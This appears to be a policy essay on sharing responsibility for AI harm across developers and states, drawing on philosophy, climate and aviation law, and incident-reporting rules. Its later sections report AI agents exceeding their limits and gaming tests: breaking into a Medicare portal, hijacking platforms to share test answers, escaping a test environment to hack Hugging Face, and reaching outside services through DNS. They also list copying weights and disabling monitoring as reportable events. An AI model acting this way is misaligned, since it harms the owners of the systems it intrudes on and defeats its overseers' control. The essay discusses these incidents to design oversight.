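A developer that installs an unnecessary safeguard can reasonably ask why it should bear any cost when it did nothing wrong. Miller answers by starting with the bad situation and then looking for someone to deal with it. He calls the duty to put it right remedial responsibility. Thom Brooks, a political philosopher at Durham University, quotes him as saying that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, and that we must therefore hold some person or group responsible for doing so.

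Miller imagines a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, but the waste turns out to have done lasting damage. Miller does not blame the polluter, since blame requires that he knew or should have known of the harm, but thinks he must repair the damage or pay compensation. This duty may lapse if the causal link is very indirect, or if the process brought large benefits to the wider community. AI developers would probably argue that both exceptions apply to them. The argument that the link is indirect would be weak for a company whose own agent broke into a portal, but stronger for one whose downloadable model a stranger had modified.

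Causing damage is only one way to acquire the duty. Akhtar's (2009) review of David Miller's main book on the subject, *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, lists the links that can tie someone to a victim: moral responsibility, causal responsibility, benefit, capacity and community. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a causal link and, through its logs, the capacity to investigate, while Services Australia could repair its portal. The United States had the capacity to set rules for such tests, and it benefits from hosting the industry. These duties can be assigned without a finding of fault, but somebody has to assign them because, as Miller warns, each party can leave a duty to the others when it falls on humanity as a whole.

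The links can point to different parties, and Miller gives no formula for ranking them. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state that caused the suffering and was to blame for it might escape the duty to remedy it. He adds that no international mechanism enforces the duty on the state that has it. The first objection is serious if the assignment is final, but less so if whoever steps in first can later recover the cost from whoever was at fault, as the oil funds can.

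Choosing by capacity also avoids what Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls the "disentanglement problem". When many parties contribute to harm through one complex system, it is nearly impossible to work out each one's share, but it is often much easier to see what each can do about the harm. Iwaki accepts that this leaves a coordination problem, because a remedy that needs many parties also needs a forum where they can agree on who does what. For AI, this is an argument for creating an international body before anyone has divided up responsibility, since the division is part of what the body would have to discuss.

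In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave a different reason for acting without a culprit. She began with clothing factories that had abusive conditions. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and its orders passed through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before they reached the factories. Each firm could point to pressure from the firm above it. The usual "liability model" assigns responsibility to a particular party whose voluntary act caused the harm, and Young argued that it misses most of what keeps such a system going.

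Under Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a duty to change it. The duty mainly concerns the future, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. Those with more power over the process generally owe more. The duty implies no blame, and even victims may share it. Young still applied the liability model to factory owners who broke the law. She also thought that accused people tend to get defensive and look for someone else to blame, which makes joint action harder.

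Young's model fits some AI problems better than others. If developers test agents with too little supervision because each fears falling behind, no company can safely stop alone, and punishing one company would not end the practice. A break-in with a known source is closer to the cases she left to liability.

*Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on Young's later book, disputes her view that holding one contributor liable absolves the others. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable. The essay also notes that blaming Nike helped to mobilise consumers against sweatshops. Both points seem right, and they suggest that Young drew too sharp a contrast between liability and her own model of responsibility. But a court can hold both fire-lighters liable only because it knows who they are. Her model is more useful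 when there isn't enough evidence to identify who caused the harm, though her 2006 essay left open how much each party owes, which is what negotiators mostly argue about.

Climate law has tried to settle how states should share the duty to act. Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". All must protect the environment, but some must do more, depending on how much they have contributed to the damage and what technology and money they have. Neither criterion requires a finding that a state broke the law. The United States accepted the principle as a description of rich countries' leadership but formally stated that it was not accepting any obligation or liability.

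This vagueness let states adopt a climate convention in 1992 without agreeing on who was to blame for warming, but it postponed the argument until somebody had to pay. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for developed countries. The US Senate had already resolved, by 95 votes to 0, to oppose such a treaty unless developing countries also took on commitments, and the United States never ratified it. Vanderheiden's *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* called the dispute over who should pay the primary obstacle to an effective climate regime, though it was written before the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target. So states can start without agreeing on responsibility, but they may make little progress if the costs are large.

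An AI agreement could copy the principle without the division between rich and poor countries. China counts as a developing country under the climate convention, yet it hosts some of the world's leading AI developers. It would make more sense to give the heaviest duties to states that host frontier developers, because those states contribute most to the risk and can do most to reduce it. Countries that mainly use AI could have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

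### The case for waiting

Even if it is fair to act before anyone has established fault, it may be unwise, partly because early rules could fix the wrong design. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A 2023 treaty based on the computing power used in initial training, or on tests before release, would already need rewriting, and treaties are slow to change.

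In the example with two developers, suppose there is an even chance that the safeguard doesn't work at all. Binding both developers would cost 20 and leave an expected harm of 15, for a total of 35, which is worse than doing nothing. If waiting would reveal both the right developer and a safeguard that works, it would be the best choice as long as the harm in the meantime stayed below 20.

This is a strong argument against putting technical thresholds and test methods into a treaty. Legislators can partly address it by making the details easy to change. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold for training computation but lets the European Commission amend it without a new law. The argument is much weaker against a duty to keep logs or to warn a foreign government of an intrusion. Those duties would be useful under almost any later design, and they would produce some of the evidence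 needed to choose that design. Under Principle 18 of the Rio Declaration, states are already expected to notify other states immediately of emergencies likely to have sudden harmful effects on those states' environment, whoever is to blame.

Early rules can also burden parties that are not responsible. With two possible parties, binding both wastes 10, and the waste grows with each party added. If any of four developers might control the risk, binding them all costs 40, which is more than the harm it prevents. A small company may struggle to afford even a modest duty. Reimbursement reduces the unfairness if the party that should pay is eventually identified and solvent.

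But the people harmed during a delay are usually blameless too, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to wait. Most people also accept small burdens that imply no suspicion, such as airport screening of every passenger. The objection therefore counts mainly against expensive safeguards for many companies. A cheaper measure that cost each of the four developers 1 and prevented only a fifth of the harm would save 6 for a total cost of 4.

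Another reason to wait is that sharing the cost can weaken the incentive to take care. Part of Miller's own defence of the rule that polluters should pay is that it discourages pollution. A fund that everyone pays into regardless of conduct would not have that effect, as the earlier figures on levies showed. Assigning duties by capacity could also discourage a government from building a good AI safety institute, since other countries may then expect it to investigate their incidents as well.

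These are good objections to schemes that share the cost of compensation regardless of conduct. They hardly apply to shared duties of prevention, because a developer that must monitor its own agents cannot meet that duty by relying on others to monitor theirs. Even for compensation, a right to recover the money from whoever was at fault preserves some of the incentive to take care. States that help because they have the capacity could also be paid for it, so that greater competence does not just mean higher costs.

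Sunstein raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both. Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in healthcare and scientific research, so a rule that held back a dangerous model might also hold back treatments.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is, and forget that regulation has effects of its own. The Medicare breach comes to mind more easily than a patient whose treatment came a year late. He adds that some people invoke precaution out of self-interest, as European farmers did against American competitors who were more likely to grow genetically modified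 crops. A government could easily invoke it against a foreign AI company for the same reason.

Sachs replies that the fear of paralysis is exaggerated. Countries have licensed drugs for decades without becoming paralyzed, and a regulator can let a company show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. He also argues that whoever bears the burden of proof has a reason to do the research. American chemicals law put that burden on the government, and basic toxicity data are missing for the vast majority of chemicals in household goods. His argument also applies well to AI, because developers hold most of the evidence. But Sachs concedes that the strong principle should not govern every risk, and drug approval has delayed useful medicines.

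Sunstein seems right that a strong principle cannot be a general rule. His objection is serious against bans, pauses and licensing systems that keep models off the market. It is much weaker against logs, warnings and investigations, whose risks, such as revealing an unrepaired flaw to hackers, are fairly small. Nor does his argument support waiting, because he counts inaction among the risky steps and cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly, including asbestos and DES, the drug in the *Sindell* case. His argument implies that states should compare the risks of acting with the risks of delay, as the simple example with two developers does.

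The last argument is that countries can learn from each other's experiments. If Australia adopts a "failure to prevent" offence, the EU relies on product liability and American states try something else, everyone can eventually see which works best. A single global rule would prevent that comparison. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration also recognises that one country's standards may be inappropriate and too costly for another. National law already applies in the meantime, and if it keeps the harm low enough, waiting for a clearer answer is the better choice even by the calculation above.

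Louis Brandeis, a judge on the US Supreme Court, made the classic case for letting individual states experiment with policy in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". Experiments with AI rules often do put other countries at risk. If a state that hosts AI developers tries light rules on testing agents, some of the harm from a failure falls on countries that had no say. Many countries are also limited in which rules they can try. Australia can experiment with rules for its own deployers and for products sold there, but only the few states that host frontier developers can easily try out rules for how those companies train and test their models. And nobody can compare results unless countries record incidents in roughly the same way, which itself takes some international agreement.

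The value of experiments therefore counts against uniform rules on liability and on how companies use AI domestically, but it is compatible with common aims that each country pursues in its own way. Miller recommends this approach for the climate. Under his proposal, an international authority would set targets, monitor compliance and name countries that don't comply, but each country would choose its own policies. He does not think this needs a world government, because states will generally keep to a fair agreement if they can see that others are doing so. That may be optimistic for AI, because a company's internal tests are much harder to observe from abroad than a power station's emissions.

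## Does uncertainty make states more or less likely to agree?

A government can agree that it should act now and still reject a particular treaty. Views differ on how uncertainty about AI harm will affect that choice. Optimists argue that states tend to choose a fair rule when they do not know whether it will help or hurt them. Pessimists argue that uncertainty gives every state a reason to hold back and let others bear the burden. Both views have decent support, largely because they concern different kinds of uncertainty.

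### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the optimistic view in their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. People who argue over a single decision usually know what they stand to gain from it. When they choose a rule that will apply to many kinds of cases for decades, they know much less, so they have a reason to pick one they would find acceptable in any position. The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people imagine that they know nothing about themselves. Liberty Fund (2013) explains that Buchanan replaced the imaginary veil with people's real uncertainty about their future.

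Buchanan's standard example was accident liability, according to Econlib, an economics website. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause the next accident or suffer it, so nearly everyone should be able to agree on who pays. Econlib's book review, *Rules for Non-Radicals*, accepts that this uncertainty makes agreement easier, but leaves open whether it is enough to produce the unanimity the argument needs.

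Treaties bind only the states that consent, so they need something close to unanimity. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), arguing that states often bargain over rules without being able to tell how those rules will affect them years later. A 1998 model by the economists Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin supports this. In the model, three countries did better if they negotiated before learning which of them would benefit most from cutting pollution, because once they knew, those with little to gain stayed out. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, examined whether this holds more generally and proposed payments between countries to offset the effect of learning too much.

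Uncertainty may make it easier for states to agree on a rule if they don't know whether it will help or hurt them. But governments already know a lot about whose developers could be held liable for AI harm. The United States knows that many of the leading developers are American, and most countries know that they have none. Governments are much less sure who the victims will be, because an AI agent could get into a hospital network in any country, including the one where its developer works. The argument is therefore more convincing for rules on preventing and reporting incidents than for rules on who pays.

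### Experiments with a hidden threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) provides laboratory evidence for the pessimistic view. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

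If a group shares the cost equally, each player buys 15 chips for €6 in total. If the other nine buy their share, a player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses €15, plus the 75 cents that the missing chips would have earned them. A player therefore earns more by contributing, as long as the others do.

In that version, the players knew both the size of the loss and the threshold. In other versions, one or both were unknown. An unknown loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and an unknown threshold anything from 100 to 200 chips. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

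| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, since players had about as much reason to avoid a loss averaging €15 as a certain loss of €15. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Players who faced that uncertainty proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

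If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra €1 chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also earns 5 cents from the chip. So the buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents, although the ten players together gain €2.

By the same arithmetic, an extra €1 chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips (€15 divided by 95 cents). *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty cooperation can survive, using ten groups of ten students for each of five ranges.

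| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version bought enough chips to have at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. So a fairly small increase in uncertainty ended cooperation, roughly where the theory predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups.

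### What the game shows about AI

Debates about AI often fail to separate how bad a disaster would be from how far developers can go before one happens. If states behave like the students, better estimates of the damage will do little for cooperation, but a precise and credible threshold for disaster would help. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, the danger of crossing it enforces the agreement. AI has no such threshold. Scientists can at least measure carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe. The students also knew the exact odds, while AI experts disagree about the odds of a catastrophe.

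However, much AI harm may involve no threshold. The Medicare breach was one of several intrusions that year, and each improvement in how developers supervise their agents would probably have prevented some of them. Such precautions do some good even if other states do less than they should. Where a threshold exists, doubt about its location is not entirely harmful to cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that players cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

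Ten students also differ from ten governments in important ways. The students played for real only once, so they could not renegotiate or punish anyone who cheated. They were all in the same position, whereas a few states host most of the leading AI developers and may gain from getting ahead of each other. Everyone in a group suffered the same loss and nobody owed compensation, so the game did not test the veil of uncertainty. We cannot use it to estimate how likely an AI treaty is. It does show that talking and pledging may achieve very little when each party does better by breaking its word than by keeping it, which is a reason to worry about relying on declarations from AI summits.

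Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of disaster. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships used technical standards that became more attractive as more countries adopted them. Srinivasan's proposed identity standards for AI agents might work similarly, because a tag that links an agent to its developer becomes more useful as more countries' systems recognise it.

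### Designing institutions for what states do not know

Political scientists have also studied how states adapt their agreements to uncertainty. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states deliberately design institutions to suit the problem they face. They looked at who may join, which issues an institution covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls decisions and how easily the terms can change. They also distinguished three kinds of uncertainty and expected each to lead to different design choices.

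| What states are unsure about | Example from AI | Expected design |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: what other states are doing | Whether another state really supervises its developers' tests | A central body that collects and shares information |
| The state of the world: what their actions will lead to | Which safeguards work, and who will end up bearing the cost | Pooled research, vetoes and flexible terms |
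| Preferences: what other states want | Whether a rival wants safety or just wants to slow others down | Restricted membership |

A central body helps when states doubt each other's behaviour, because it lets them tell a deliberate breach from an honest mistake before they retaliate. When states are unsure what an agreement will lead to, they can share the cost of finding out, insist on a veto in case it goes badly, or agree to change the terms later. These remedies can conflict, since a veto that protects a cautious state also lets it block a change to the terms that everyone else needs.

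Restricted membership reveals what states want only if joining requires something that insincere states would be reluctant to do. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants change their domestic economic rules first, which deters states that do not intend to comply. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 AI governance bodies and agreements and found that several Western-led ones select members by shared values. By the reasoning of Koremenos and her co-authors, this test is not very informative, because a democracy can easily declare democratic values. A requirement to share incident records would reveal more about whether a government is willing to restrain its own companies. But excluding a state with unclear motives is a poor solution if that state hosts some of the riskiest AI development.

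The best-tested part of the theory concerns flexibility. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to give an agreement a fixed term, after which they could renegotiate it, when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk. They were less likely to do so when renegotiation was burdensome. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that 60% of a larger sample of 234 agreements involved high uncertainty about the state of the world. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, reports that more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have fixed terms.

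The 1962 coffee agreement shows why a short commitment can be easier to keep. It set export quotas to hold up the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. They could all accept a temporary division because they knew they would renegotiate it. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%, and the countries were still cooperating.

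*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Some of that difference may exist because harder subjects also call for permanent rules. Still, the finding is a problem for the veil of uncertainty, Brennan and Buchanan's idea that long-lasting rules are easier to agree on because people cannot predict their position far into the future. A long term probably helps only when states' positions could really change. If states already know who will pay, a long term only extends the payments, so they bargain harder. For AI liability, a term of perhaps five years with a duty to renegotiate therefore looks more promising than a permanent rule.

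Alexander Wendt, whom Koremenos and her co-authors invited to comment on their project, objected that it did not test rational choice against rival or deeper explanations and offered too little guidance on which institutions states ought to build. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that the theory overlooks earlier agreements between the same states, which influence the terms of new ones. The evidence on treaty duration is also limited because the samples include only agreements that states concluded. They show how states coped with uncertainty when they did agree, but not how often uncertainty prevented agreement.

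### Why a leading state might refuse liability and accept prevention

The veil and the temptation to hold back both matter in a simple example with two states. The host state is home to the leading developers, and the user state mainly uses their products. AI incidents cost the host 10 a year and the user 20.

The host state can make its developers supervise their agents properly. Doing so would cost it 6 and prevent 5 of harm at home and 10 in the user state. The user state can secure its own systems and supervise its deployers, which would cost it 2 and prevent 1 of harm at home and 3 in the host state. Neither state has a reason to act alone, because the host would spend 6 to save itself 5 and the user would spend 2 to save itself 1.

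Under a prevention agreement, both states take these precautions. Under a liability agreement, the host must also pay 9 for the harm that still occurs in the user state. The example assumes, in liability's favor, that the prospect of paying leads to all the same precautions. The table shows each state's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

| Agreement | Host state | User state | Both together |
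|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | +2 | +9 | +11 |
| Liability | −7 | +18 | +11 |

The two agreements do equally well overall, but the host will sign only the one on prevention. It gains 2 from prevention because the precautions save it 8 and cost it 6. It refuses liability because the expected bill of 9 is larger than that gain. In practice its companies would pay most of the bill, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed is likely to count much of their loss as its own.

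The host might have signed both agreements if it had not known that it would be the host. A state with an even chance of being the host would expect to gain 5.5 from the liability agreement, and it would still expect to gain as long as it put that chance below 72%. Britain or South Korea might reasonably do so when looking 20 years ahead, but the United States could hardly do so today. The calculation would be different for two leading states that expected to harm each other about equally, because their liability payments would roughly cancel out.

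Uncertainty about the size of the harm makes liability look even worse to the host. A bill that averages 9 a year could mean paying 9 every year, or a 1% chance each year of paying 900. Koremenos and her co-authors assume that states are averse to risk, and such a state would find the second much more frightening. The cost of the precautions is easier to predict.

A ceiling on payments could therefore persuade the host to agree. If it never had to pay more than 1 a year, it would gain 1 from the liability agreement and the user would gain 10. The user could also offer something worth more than 7 to the host, such as easier access to the user's market, or threaten to restrict that access. In the 2001 project, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach studied environmental agreements in which some states pollute and others suffer, and found that weak victims tend to seek rewards for the polluter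 while strong ones prefer sanctions. The European Union could perhaps threaten to restrict American developers' access to its market, but a small country would have little to offer or withhold.

The host might also refuse to agree to prevention if it feared that slower testing would let a rival outside the agreement catch up. If it put that loss at 3, signing would leave it 1 worse off. The agreement would then need to include the rival or stick to less demanding precautions. Even after signing, the host could gain by quietly dropping its precautions while the user kept to its own, because the host would save 6 and lose only 5. The user would need some way to detect this.

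After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states behaved much as the example suggests. Within five months they adopted treaties on early notice of nuclear accidents and on helping each other in an emergency. Compensation arrangements took much longer, and the convention on a shared international fund did not enter into force until 2015.

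## How can AI incidents be reported and investigated without first assigning blame?

Preventing accidents depends on knowing what went wrong, but the people who know most about an accident often risk the most by talking. In civil aviation, safety investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, while courts and prosecutors decide separately whether anyone should pay damages or go to prison. Nuclear law imposes a simpler duty to warn other states. AI has a few reporting laws with high thresholds, some voluntary disclosures, and an agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel that neither country has described in detail.

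### Air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, contains the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Under the annex, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

The state where an aircraft accident happens normally investigates it. It must notify the state that registered the aircraft, the airline's home state, and the states of the designer and the manufacturer. For larger aircraft, it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. It must send these notices quickly, even if details are missing. Each notified state may appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part as advisers to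 these representatives, so investigators get their expertise without giving them control. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

The investigating state must keep certain records, including cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, for the investigation alone. However, a national authority may release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to current and future investigations. Countries treat the final report differently. American law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report in a suit for damages, though they can use the factual material behind it. In 2014, England's Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to rely on an official accident report.

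Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within 12 months. Their recommendations are not binding, but a state that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days, saying what it will do or why it will not act.

The case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, lost over eastern Ukraine in 2014, shows that investigators can establish what happened without first deciding who is to blame, even when states accuse each other. Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, the home of most of the 298 victims. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down and that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close its airspace. The Board left the question of who had fired the missile to a separate criminal investigation, and a Dutch court convicted three men in 2022. Airlines could therefore use the Board's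 findings to reconsider their routes over war zones seven years before the verdict.

States do not always comply. The airline association IATA found that they had published reports on only 57% of accidents between 2018 and 2023. Even a prompt investigation does not guarantee that a fault will be fixed quickly. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, more than three months after Indonesia's preliminary report on the first crash. Although the crash investigations were not meant to assign blame, Boeing still faced a criminal charge in the United States, which it agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle.

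### The duty to warn after Chernobyl

Radiation alarms at a Swedish power station revealed the Chernobyl accident to the rest of Europe after the Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in September 1986, requires a state to notify "forthwith" the states that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply information that helps others limit the consequences. Each party also names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock.

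The duty does not depend on fault, and the convention leaves liability to other law. A state has to report the cause only as far as it has established or can assume one. The duty applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention's main weakness is that the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release is that significant.

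Few accidents have tested the convention. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent the IAEA regular information, but South Korea complained that it had no proper warning before the plant's operator released about 11,500 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, detectors across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, but no state reported an accident. A large group of scientists later traced the release to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant, which Russia denied. The concentrations in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could perhaps have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if Mayak was the source. The convention seems to work tolerably when a government cannot hide an accident, but poorly when the government can plausibly call the accident insignificant.

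### Which AI incidents must developers report?

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four situations:

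- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

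New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that all three states require reporting only for critical safety incidents of this kind.

The break-ins of 2026 mostly fell below these thresholds. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. In July, they escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked other companies. None of these incidents, nor the Medicare breach, is known to have injured anyone. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI was probably not legally required to disclose its incidents. The Hugging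 Face escape comes closest to the fourth situation, but it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide whether that is so, much as a government is under the nuclear convention.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold but a different gap. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under a voluntary code of practice, the first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. However, the Act's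 definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It would probably not cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, even if the server had been in the EU.

California and New York both direct reports to their own officials. Neither state requires anyone to warn a foreign government or the owner of the computer, and Australia needed such a warning in August.

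### What developers disclose, and who holds the logs

Developers have filled part of this gap voluntarily. OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, along with reports of individual cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. One describes an agent that used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Stone notes that OpenAI said it had paused some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls. He gives OpenAI some credit for this but thinks the law must require disclosure.

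The reports help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own systems, but the company chooses what to publish. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki or RubyGems incidents until outside researchers had found them, and *Media Monitor* adds that OpenAI has still not released some crucial details of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine that attack, but it restricted their access, limited the length of the investigation and kept the final say over publication. An airline has none of these powers in an accident investigation under Annex 13.

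Public authorities in the United States have had to improvise to get information about AI incidents. Alabama, Montana, California and a coalition of 15 other states have demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which were meant to stop companies from cheating their customers. A group of House Democrats had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic to release their incident logs because the evidence is on the developers' servers. Aviation rules require airliners to carry flight recorders and require the investigating state to protect the evidence, but no comparable rule requires developers to keep an agent's logs for a set period or gives foreign investigators access to them. Without such rules, an AI investigation body could do little more than comment on the developer's account.

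### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important international step so far came from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with another exchange by November, and said the two countries had also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

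The difference may only reflect Donald Trump's preference in names. But the texts do not define an incident either, so the two governments have not publicly agreed on what the channel is for. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina shares this worry and recommends communication mechanisms for incidents because a sweeping framework between the two countries is "unrealistic".

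Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent added that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their spoken accounts of the understanding don't specify a threshold, contact point or procedure for the alert channel.

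Earlier contacts between the United States and China are not very reassuring. The two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. An existing channel can also go unused, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

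Still, a channel is cheap and does not require either government to accept blame. It would be more useful if the two governments practised using it on small incidents, since they are most likely to misread a message if it is the first one and comes in the middle of a crisis.

### Choosing the trigger, the clock and the recipient

Either a harm or an event could trigger an international duty to report. Most of the American definition relies on harm, which has the advantage of producing few reports. But somebody has to estimate the damage before the duty applies, and the Medicare breach would never have qualified. Annex 13 also covers "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, and lists examples such as near-collisions. An AI duty could similarly list events that a developer can recognise from its own records. The clearest example is an agent getting into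 a computer outside the developer's control without permission. Others might be an agent copying its own weights elsewhere or switching off its monitoring.

The list of incidents that require an immediate report has to be short, because reporting every failed attempt to open a locked page would make the serious cases hard to find. Developers could report successful intrusions immediately and the total number of failed attempts every few months.

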